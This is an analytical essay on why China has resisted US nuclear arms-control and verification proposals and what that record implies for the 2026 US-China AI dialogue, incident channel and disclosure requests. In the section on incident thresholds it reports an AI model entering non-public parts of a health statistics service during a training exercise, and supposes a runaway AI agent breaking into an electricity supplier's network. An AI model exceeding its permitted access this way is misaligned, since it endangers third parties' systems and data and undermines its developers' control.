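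Sometimes China may have been unable to give a good answer. Zhao (2020) wrote that China's arms control experts were scattered and lacked a strong voice, so talks would make no progress without the support of top leaders. By 2024 he thought the experts had lost more influence. Many of them learned about the new silo fields from foreign researchers, and Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Under Xi, officials have much more reason to go along with the build-up than to suggest restraint.

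The armed forces have not filled the gap. Xi's purges of senior officers have been particularly severe in the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear weapons. Generals who fear being thought disloyal are less and less willing to support anything as politically risky as arms control negotiations, according to Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*. Wu wants Beijing to set up a body in which its ministries and armed forces would make arms control decisions together.

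The United States made this problem slightly worse when the Pentagon stopped funding the unofficial talks in 2019. Wu points out that those talks had given Rocket Force officers a chance to watch nuclear discussions and gain the confidence to take part in official ones.

All this fits the November 2023 meeting, when Sun Xiaobo could not answer many of Mallory Stewart's questions, but it is less convincing as a reason for refusing to meet at all. China found the people to negotiate the test-ban treaty in the 1990s and to host hundreds of chemical weapons inspections. A leader who can have 320 silos built within a few years could also assemble a negotiating team, so the lack of one probably reflects his priorities.

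### The complaint against Washington

Many Chinese writers would say that these explanations wrongly blame China instead of the United States. In July 2026, *Arms Control Today* published a Chinese view, *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?*, which the magazine summarises as a complaint that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously".

The main concern is whether the United States accepts that China should be able to retaliate. If both countries can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, a situation specialists call mutual vulnerability, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, took part in unofficial talks on this in Shanghai in March 2024. In the article that Yuan introduces, he writes that American scholars had said in earlier rounds that the United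 States could accept being vulnerable to China, though it would not say so openly. This time, he writes, a well-known American said that the United States could accept retaliation with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds.

Liu found this alarming. He reasoned that if the United States does not intend to strike first, a larger Chinese ability to retaliate should not trouble it. If it does object, he argued, it may want to keep the option of attacking China's nuclear forces or threatening to do so in a crisis.

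Chinese experts see the same intention in American missile defences. In 2019 Trump said the aim was to destroy any missile launched at the United States, "anywhere, anytime, anyplace". He is now building the Golden Dome missile defence system, and Wu says Washington's long-standing policy is to accept no limits on such systems. Peczeli and colleagues write that, according to the nuclear expert Li Bin, Chinese scholars think the United States is abandoning strategic stability while asking China to discuss it.

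The Chinese also complain about how the United States conducts itself. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea said that Washington could win an arms race by spending its rival "into oblivion", and senior officials considered resuming nuclear tests to force China to negotiate, as Zhao (2020) noted that August. Wu argues that such pressure only confirms the Chinese belief that arms control is a political weapon. Hiim and Trøan, two Norwegian researchers who studied a decade of Chinese writing on arms control, found that many strategists regarded American proposals as a trap to preserve US superiority. In March 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, declared in the headline of a commentary that China would not fall into the "trap" (Tracking People's Daily, *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

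Liu also objects that Americans equate arms control with disarmament. He thinks the main purpose of arms control is to reduce nuclear risks, and that China has a good record of doing so. He credits Beijing with initiating the P5 statement of January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won, and cites its proposal for a treaty on no first use. Rust makes a similar case from the American side, writing that China does not refuse to engage on arms control but "simply refuses to engage on one-sided terms".

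Much of China's complaint is fair. Hiim and Trøan, who consider Chinese scepticism excessive, agree that American officials had made few specific proposals that could suit China's interests. Washington's November 2023 proposals were specific but left out missile defence, which China cared about most. Fiona Cunningham has suggested that Washington consider nuclear and non-nuclear strategic weapons together in stability talks with China, according to the South China Morning Post. That would at least put China's main concern on the agenda.

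But "never" is an exaggeration. Frank Rose offered to discuss missile defence in 2014, and the Party leadership refused. Sun Xiaobo could have presented China's concerns as proposals in Washington in 2023, but according to Stewart he made no proposals.

Liu's argument also overlooks that Americans with no plan to strike first still have reason to worry about a larger Chinese arsenal, because China might use it to deter them from defending Taiwan. According to Zhao, some Chinese military writings discuss threatening to use nuclear weapons first in response to major conventional attacks, apparently without treating the threat itself as a breach of the no-first-use pledge. He recommends that Beijing reassure its neighbours that it will not attack them, because their fears make it harder for Washington to accept a more stable nuclear relationship with China.

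Deep distrust is also an odd reason to refuse verification. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much, and they used inspections so they would not have to rely on trust. China could have demanded to inspect American missile bases in return for opening its own. Instead it has asked Washington for a no-first-use pledge, which nobody could verify.

### What Shenzhen fits

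The agreement of November 2026 counts most clearly against China's objection to format, since the dialogue is trilateral. It also shows that the gap in numbers does not prevent China from discussing nuclear risks with the two larger powers. It is much weaker evidence about China's position on limits. The day before the summit, Hui Zhang urged the leaders in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026) to agree on principles for an agreement and tell their experts to start negotiating. The leaders promised a dialogue but announced no negotiations.

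China agreed to a dialogue when it had about a sixth as many warheads as the United States, which makes it harder to extend Dotson's view of 2020 from limits to talks. The agreement fits better with Wu's view that China would become more interested in risk reduction as it grew more confident in its forces. It also suggests that a weak arms control bureaucracy does not prevent a meeting that Xi himself wants. In 2020, Zhao advised foreign leaders to approach Xi directly, because even a symbolic endorsement from him could start a debate within China. The bureaucracy will still matter, though, if the diplomats Xi sends cannot answer questions.

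Trump and Xi were on good terms and the Taiwan package was on hold, so it is impossible to tell whether China agreed because it trusted Washington a little more or in exchange for the hold. Feng suggests that Xi also wants calm before the Communist Party's congress in late 2027, a motive that would have little to do with nuclear weapons.

Trump claims that China offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own. If true, this would be the best evidence yet that the number of weapons matters to Beijing, and it would count against the idea that China insists on finishing its build-up first. But China may have set a condition it knew Trump would reject, as Fu Cong did in 2020.

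Concealment, an unfinished build-up and distrust of the United States are all reasons for China to refuse limits and inspections, so further refusals of either will not show which reason matters most. China's answer on launch notices would be more informative, because such notices neither expose its hidden missiles nor slow the build-up. If China agrees to exchange notices with the United States in the new dialogue, secrecy and the build-up may be enough to explain what it still refuses. If it ignores the request again while relations are good and the arms package is on hold, distrust will seem a more important reason, or China may be holding out for better terms.

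## What the United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI

China has yet to accept American proposals for missile launch notices, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for telling each other about AI incidents, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their leaders had by then been trying for almost three years to get official talks on AI going.

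### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi endorsed further consultations on arms control and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The second arms control consultation never took place, but the AI meeting was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, about two weeks after a US official said that China had declined to meet again on nuclear weapons.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists among the participants China's state planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Mallory Stewart had wanted similarly broad attendance at the arms control consultation six months earlier. The two sides explained their approaches to AI safety. The Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested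 against American restrictions on their AI industry.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks "modest". The two governments held no second meeting under Biden. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) describes it as remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official dialogue.

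Biden and Xi reached their main agreement on AI in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to an article on the digital newsstand Magzter, this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Success was uncertain because talking to Washington about AI and nuclear security would set China apart from Russia.

The promise only rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. It still allows AI to be used to analyze radar and satellite data and alert officers to incoming missiles, and such a system could mislead the person who formally decides whether to launch. China also disclosed no information when it agreed to the promise.

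### From a protocol to a channel

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, as Guo Jiakun confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Malay Mail (2026). The US company Anthropic had recently withheld its powerful model Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it.

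Bessent was asking for restraint more than for information, since each government could guard its own country's models without telling the other anything about them. By mid-September the two sides had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI, with Bessent leading the American side. But AI shared the agenda with trade when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for economic consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, after three paragraphs on trade. China's Commerce Ministry still counted the meeting as the first dialogue on AI.

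At these talks, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Both governments announced the incident channel within a week. By comparison, six months after making their nuclear risk-reduction proposals, American officials were still waiting for a substantive answer.

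### One agreement under two names

The White House published its account of the September summit late on the 25th, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own the next day. The two accounts are nearly identical on AI. In the American text, as quoted by Stan, the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The Chinese list of results has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese ministry expected it "in" November.

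Officials from the two countries must have agreed on the wording of these sentences together. The two governments' statements on the November 2023 arms control consultation had far less in common. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese text as "light on details", but the American text gives no more detail on AI.

SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, which he had used at the United Nations that month. Researchers usually reserve the term for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. When Bessent said "super intelligence" in a November speech,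 Xinhua's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026) replaced it with "artificial intelligence". Xi may have accepted the term in conversation without meaning to adopt it, or the White House may have mistaken politeness for agreement.

The two names could lead to disputes over what the channel covers. If an ordinary model mistakenly cuts off a city's electricity, that is clearly an AI incident, but an official could argue that it has nothing to do with super intelligence.

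### What would count as an incident

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

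A recent case shows how much depends on the threshold for reporting. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The United States would probably have had no reason to tell China about this if the channel covered only threats to national security, as Washington proposed, but would have had to if it covered every case in which a model enters a system its developers did not intend it to enter.

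Some people in China seem to want the wider rule. After the September summit, people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* sets out a possible agenda. The two governments would first agree on how to grade risks and on which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if either government fails to report one.

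The account's call for reporting deadlines, and for consequences for missing them, is not official policy and may have been meant to test reactions. But it goes further than anything American officials have proposed in public. It is also surprising from a Chinese state outlet, given how Beijing has treated requests for notice of missile launches.

It is just as unclear what should follow an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. Xiao had raised the same danger in May, according to aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue*.

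Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent during a test and the agent breaks into the network of an American electricity supplier. The supplier's engineers would see an intrusion from China. Chinese officials might persuade the US government that it was an accident by calling promptly, but a government that had ordered an attack could make the same call. To be believed, they would probably also have to provide something the Americans could check, such as a log of the agent's actions or instructions for stopping it. They would have to decide within hours how much to reveal about the company's system, which would be difficult without rules agreed beforehand.

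It is also unclear whom each side would call. Bessent and He, who led the September talks, are economic officials. When a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, according to Beijing Daily. The two countries' armed forces have separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. A break-in at an electricity supplier might concern both the armed forces and the officials who negotiated the AI channel, and the two governments have not explained how the two channels would work together.

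### Bessent's speech

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. Each would also be able to alert the other promptly to a serious incident involving its models.

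Developers test a new model to learn, for example, whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. The practices Bessent referred to are presumably the testing methods: which dangers the testers look for, how they question the model and what result should delay its release. China could explain all of this without revealing how any of its models had performed. The exchange could still be valuable, because a laboratory in either country might learn of a danger it had not thought to test for.

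But Bessent was describing what Washington expected, and China had not publicly agreed to it. China did not mention testing in its summary of the September agreement. Shi and Liu's report of the speech includes the shared risks and the misunderstandings but not the testing practices or the alerts.

### Whether the November round took place

By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the exchange they had promised for that month. By early December there was still no public report of a separate session, so people outside the two governments don't know whether one took place.

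The two governments may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, and he travelled there with Trump. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Ng also reports that a new US-China Board of Trade had first met by video on 13 November, and that China's Commerce Ministry then made the meeting public. A formal AI session would probably have been made public too. But American and Chinese officials kept their contacts on nuclear weapons quiet for months in 2026, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that no AI session took place.

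The Americans made two claims about AI agreements reached in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, Sputnik reported.

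If Bessent's account is right, the agreement extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. But it is also weaker than that statement, because a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Some warships already have defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, since a human would be too slow. An admiral could say that a human was involved because an officer had switched the system on. Much would depend on the agreement's exact wording, which Bessent only paraphrased.

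Trump's claim is harder to assess. He did not describe any of the rules, and in 2019 he repeatedly said China was interested in arms control, which Beijing then denied. The claim is also hard to reconcile with what he and his advisers had been saying about rules for AI.

### What Washington has asked for

The table sets out what American officials are publicly known to have sought from China on AI since 2024.

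| Date | What the United States sought | What China would have to disclose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI safety | Its general approach | One meeting |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing | Joint statement |
| May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | Not specified | Agreement to hold talks |
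| September 2026 | Alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security | That an incident has happened; further details undefined | Agreement to set up a channel |
| 10 November 2026 | An exchange of practices for testing models before release | Its testing methods | No exchange reported |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Nothing | Agreement, by the US account |

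The alerts are the most specific request, and they would apply to both countries. Washington is not publicly known to have demanded that China disclose data on its models, its total computing power or its test results. American officials may have done so in private, but Bessent mentioned only practices and alerts in his speech, which was the obvious place to raise such demands.

Outside government, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution comes closest to proposing an exchange of data. According to EconoTimes, he suggested that cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, and warned that distrust could hinder even that. Both countries could share such information voluntarily, but it would reveal far less than an inventory of China's models or data centres.

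Other proposals concern procedures more than data. LaRoche wants common criteria for when to send a warning. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the dialogue could produce a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking and model theft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this more than can reasonably be expected in the next phase. It recommends regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, and says the exchange "should not be a negotiation" in which the two sides trade concessions.

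In the terms of nuclear diplomacy, the AI dialogue is a consultation and the incident channel is a risk-reduction measure. The United States has not asked China for AI inspections or limits.

### Trump's reluctance about rules

The requests are so modest partly because Trump does not want to accept much in return. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times. At the same summit Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting them.

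After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The administration had also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

China wants more countries to be heard on how to govern AI, which was the third item on Yuyuan Tantian's agenda and is roughly what Kratsios ruled out. Washington had pressed for binding rules on nuclear weapons for years while Beijing objected to the terms, but the American president was more reluctant than Xi about rules for AI, at least in public. Xi's call for human control committed him to little, because he did not specify any rule that Chinese companies would have to follow or any information that his government would share.

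### The dispute over chips

China's main grievance about AI is the American export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI models. China wants them lifted. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the talks at the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He did not name the export controls, but they are the most obvious example of what he was criticizing.

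The dispute over US technology restrictions continued through the summits of 2026. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May meeting that Beijing hoped to forestall new tariffs and export controls. In September, according to Stan, chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not arriving there. On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. China News Service reported her reply that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen amid what Ng calls fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced chips.

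According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators expected further curbs but thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. They also claimed that the Trump administration had sought the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. People who believe that have little reason to help the United States find out how advanced China's AI is.

Beijing agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while US chip export controls were in place, and it is not known to have made their removal a condition for attending. In 2024, by contrast, it suspended arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. It may not need such a condition for AI, because the same officials handle trade and AI, and He Lifeng can raise chips whenever Scott Bessent raises safety. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027.

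The controls also give China a reason to keep its computing power secret. If Beijing reported how many advanced chips it had and where they were, American officials could infer how well the controls were working and which routes Chinese buyers had used to get around them, and could then close those routes.

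## What the nuclear record implies for US requests for AI disclosure

The case for expecting Chinese secrecy about AI is that China resisted giving the United States nuclear information while it was much weaker and distrusted Washington. China is behind the United States in AI and still distrusts Washington, so by this reasoning it will also resist giving the United States information about its AI systems.

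Besides those two premises, the conclusion requires that weakness and distrust caused the nuclear refusals and that they have the same effect in AI. The first premise is a little too broad, since China has sometimes given notice of missile tests while refusing to reveal the size of its arsenal.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag in AI models range from almost nothing to more than a year. The smallest is 2.7 per cent, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That figure is based on a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. With that 39-point lead, voters would prefer the American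 model about 55 per cent of the time.

In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But the percentage means very little, because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing which answers voters prefer.

Harder tests show a bigger gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April and found it about eight months behind the best models. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek admitted to a gap of three to six months. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and by 14 months at most.

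By early December 2026 the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked only twelfth on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored 47, against 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, points out that Artificial Analysis had made the index harder in late October, and that the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it tests whether a model can do complex programming and research rather than answer questions. That seems right, and it suggests that the near-parity in the spring was partly due to easy tests.

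China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

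On these figures, China has around 2 million H100-equivalents and the five American companies have at least seven times as many, which is close to the current six-to-one ratio of warheads. But the number of smuggled chips could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's total is very uncertain.

The distrust is easier to establish. According to Huxiu, three American institutions accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the answers of American models, on 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the AI talks in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the main obstacles to the alert system that the two governments discussed that month.

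### Whether being behind explains the secrecy

Both premises are broadly true, but the nuclear record only weakly supports the link between them. China did not become more open about its arsenal as it narrowed the gap in warheads, so there is little reason to expect it to disclose more about AI just because its models catch up.

China's most defensible military reason for nuclear secrecy mostly does not apply to AI. A small nuclear force has to hide because an enemy that finds it can destroy it. A rival that learns how well DeepSeek's next model writes code cannot use that knowledge to destroy the model, and DeepSeek can keep copies. The country that is behind also tends to have fewer techniques worth stealing.

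Another weakness, being behind in technology, applies better to AI. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart (The Economist, *MAD problem*, 2026). The treaties that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made its officials wary of deals that might slow its development or leave it permanently in second place. Wu Riqiang gives a similar account of the nuclear test bans. This wariness is a reason for China to refuse limits, but it is a reason to refuse to share information only if Chinese officials expect limits to follow.

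Chinese leaders may not even think their country is weak in AI. The Chinese press reported in September and October 2026 that the gap with the United States had nearly closed, and Chinese leaders may have believed this when they agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Chinese and American officials broadly agree on which country has more warheads, but they can honestly disagree about how far behind China is in AI if they look at different tests.

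Distrust is the stronger half of the argument. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who works on international security at Tsinghua University, finds the same disagreement over AI that divided the nuclear experts, with China treating trust as a precondition for cooperation. But Xiao thinks AI is "quietly reshaping this logic" because its risks spread quickly across borders. Xiao thinks the US and China could exchange information about AI failures and accidents without trusting each other.

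### Three requests

The table applies China's objections to US nuclear arms control proposals to three possible US requests on AI: that China warn Washington of serious AI incidents, share safety test results for a company's unreleased model, and declare its large computing sites and let Americans visit them. The United States is publicly known to have made only the first request.

| China's nuclear objection | Warning of an incident | Test results for an unreleased model | Declaring or opening computing sites |
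|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger side should go first | Largely irrelevant | Relevant if the results show how far China trails | Highly relevant, since American companies own far more chips |
| A weaker side needs secrecy | Largely irrelevant | Relevant to military uses, such as hacking | Relevant to the chips more than to the buildings |
| Relations are too poor | Relevant, especially in a crisis | Relevant | Relevant |
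| The format is wrong | Irrelevant, since China accepted a two-way channel | Depends on who designs the tests | Relevant to American inspectors, less so to international ones |
| Likely answer | Yes, on loose terms | Some methods, few results | No |

### Warning of an incident

China accepted the proposal for AI alerts within a week. Someone relying only on the closest nuclear equivalent, notice of missile launches, would have expected China to ignore the proposal.

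One reason may be that China would sometimes need the warning itself. Huxiu recounts a CNN report of 18 September that an American intelligence analyst had used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed that the claim was baseless.

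Huxiu links this story to the AI talks that began two days after it appeared. The governments had already planned those talks, so the story cannot have prompted them. But it does show why Beijing might want a number to call. The argument over Chinese missile tests offers no close parallel, because there China was always the one that had to explain itself.

The record suggests that China will use the channel, as it did before the Pacific missile test, when staying silent would endanger China. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally broke into an American power company's systems, Beijing would have a strong motive to tell Washington before it mistook the break-in for an attack. Beijing would have much less motive to report a model that misbehaved inside a laboratory in Hangzhou. American satellites can detect a missile launch whether or not China announces it, but they can't detect a laboratory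 incident like this, so the United States often couldn't tell whether China had withheld a warning or had nothing to report.

China will probably also want to keep the rules vague enough to decide case by case. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not settled who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China did not want one government to set the threshold alone. That demand is reasonable, but it could leave the channel unused for a long time.

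### Test results for an unreleased model

A laboratory might test whether its new model can find unknown flaws in software in order to keep that ability from criminals. An army might want to use the same ability, which would be more useful if its rivals did not know about it. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told The Economist that data used to monitor AI safety is hard to separate from information important to AI development. Some people in China worry that requests for safety data are a ruse to take Chinese technology.

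Americans have given Beijing some grounds for this suspicion. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former US officials defended the talks as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. They were presumably trying to persuade sceptics at home, but their remarks appeared in the South China Morning Post, where people in Beijing could read them too.

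In nuclear talks, China has preferred to describe its intentions and withhold the details. It has begun to do the same with military AI. At a 2026 international summit on the subject, a Chinese representative promised to "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. If the US asked for AI disclosure, China would therefore probably explain its testing rules, perhaps describe some of its methods, and withhold most results for unreleased models.

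That may be enough for some Americans. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the two countries to discuss how to test for extreme risks but withhold some information, such as how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. The Economist describes a similar arrangement in which the two governments would use common tests without telling each other the results.

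Chinese AI developers have been more open than the nuclear record would suggest. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. DeepSeek published an estimate of how far it was behind, and no Chinese official has ever disclosed anything comparable about warheads.

These secrets also don't last long. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. British and American government institutes tested its hacking abilities and found them well below those of the best models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If China revealed a result a few weeks before foreigners could discover it themselves, it would lose little and the United States would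 gain little. The request matters most for models that a company or an army never intends to release, and China has the strongest reasons to refuse it for those models.

### Computing sites

The third request is the closest to New START, which relied on declarations and inspections. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, but finding one doesn't reveal how many chips it holds or what kind. Satellite images likewise show China's 320 new missile silos but not which ones hold missiles.

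If smugglers supplied a third of China's computing power, China would have to reveal the smuggling or make a false declaration that inspectors might expose. Epoch AI has already found one suspicious pattern from outside the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Inspectors would also learn things they were not sent to check. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an inspector checking whether a company kept a model's training below an agreed size. The inspector could also work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley expects better analysis to make this problem worse, since the tools that catch cheating also let the inspecting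 government infer more from harmless data.

Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree and left underground tests out of the treaty. The United States and China have never got as far as negotiating how many inspections to allow of China's nuclear weapons.

An international body might get more access to Chinese data centres than American officers would, since China accepts international chemical weapons inspectors. But those inspectors verify a ban on weapons China has renounced, whereas China wants more of the technology in its data centres. The record suggests that China would refuse, perhaps while offering a guided tour like the one it gave diplomats at its retired nuclear plant in Chongqing.

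### Where the comparison breaks down

China's armed forces run its nuclear arsenal, while companies build most of its AI models. Unlike the Rocket Force, companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek have to attract customers, who want to know how good a model is before they pay for it, so much information about Chinese AI will come out whatever diplomats decide. Huxiu reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models, Chinese models now handle about three times as much text as American ones.

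The Chinese government may also not have the information Washington wants. According to The Economist, the documents that accompanied DeepSeek's V4 omitted safeguards common in American laboratories, and China's laboratories may lack the time and money to test for some dangers. If a Chinese official says nothing about a model's risks, the official could be withholding the answer, or nobody may have tested for them.

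AI also has no countable unit like the warhead. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that AI fits poorly with treaties on capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, because its main effects may come through the systems it changes. They give the companies that build the most advanced models a central role in any attempt at restraint, alongside governments and weapons experts. Daley thinks large training runs can serve as the unit for now, because they need so many chips and so much power. But developers keep learning to get more from the same computing power, so a limit set this year would be less effective next year.

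China's usual argument against nuclear talks is that its arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States. The same argument would be more flexible for AI, because there is no agreed unit for measuring AI capability. China could cite a single test to tell customers that its AI is nearly level with America's, and cite its chip shortage to tell diplomats that it is behind. The United States could do the reverse, telling customers that China is behind and diplomats that it has nearly caught up.

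The biggest difference is probably that the United States has no established practice of disclosure in AI. When it sought launch notices and inspections, it was asking China to do what it already did with Russia. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses that figure to estimate that the company has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, nearly as many as China. Epoch AI has less information about other American laboratories.

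If the United States asked China for AI test results and China asked in return for results from an unreleased American model, Washington would very likely refuse. Daley notes that a country that expects its lead to last has no incentive to join a system of mutual warning, while a country that is behind may welcome one. China's refusals of nuclear talks can't help anyone predict what the United States will refuse to disclose about AI.

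### Those who draw a different lesson

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, predict almost the opposite of the three-step argument. They think China strongly favours AI arms control because it is behind and could catch up by cheating on an agreement while the United States obeyed it. In a section they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they also argue that nobody could inspect or cap what matters in AI, such as computing time and engineering talent.

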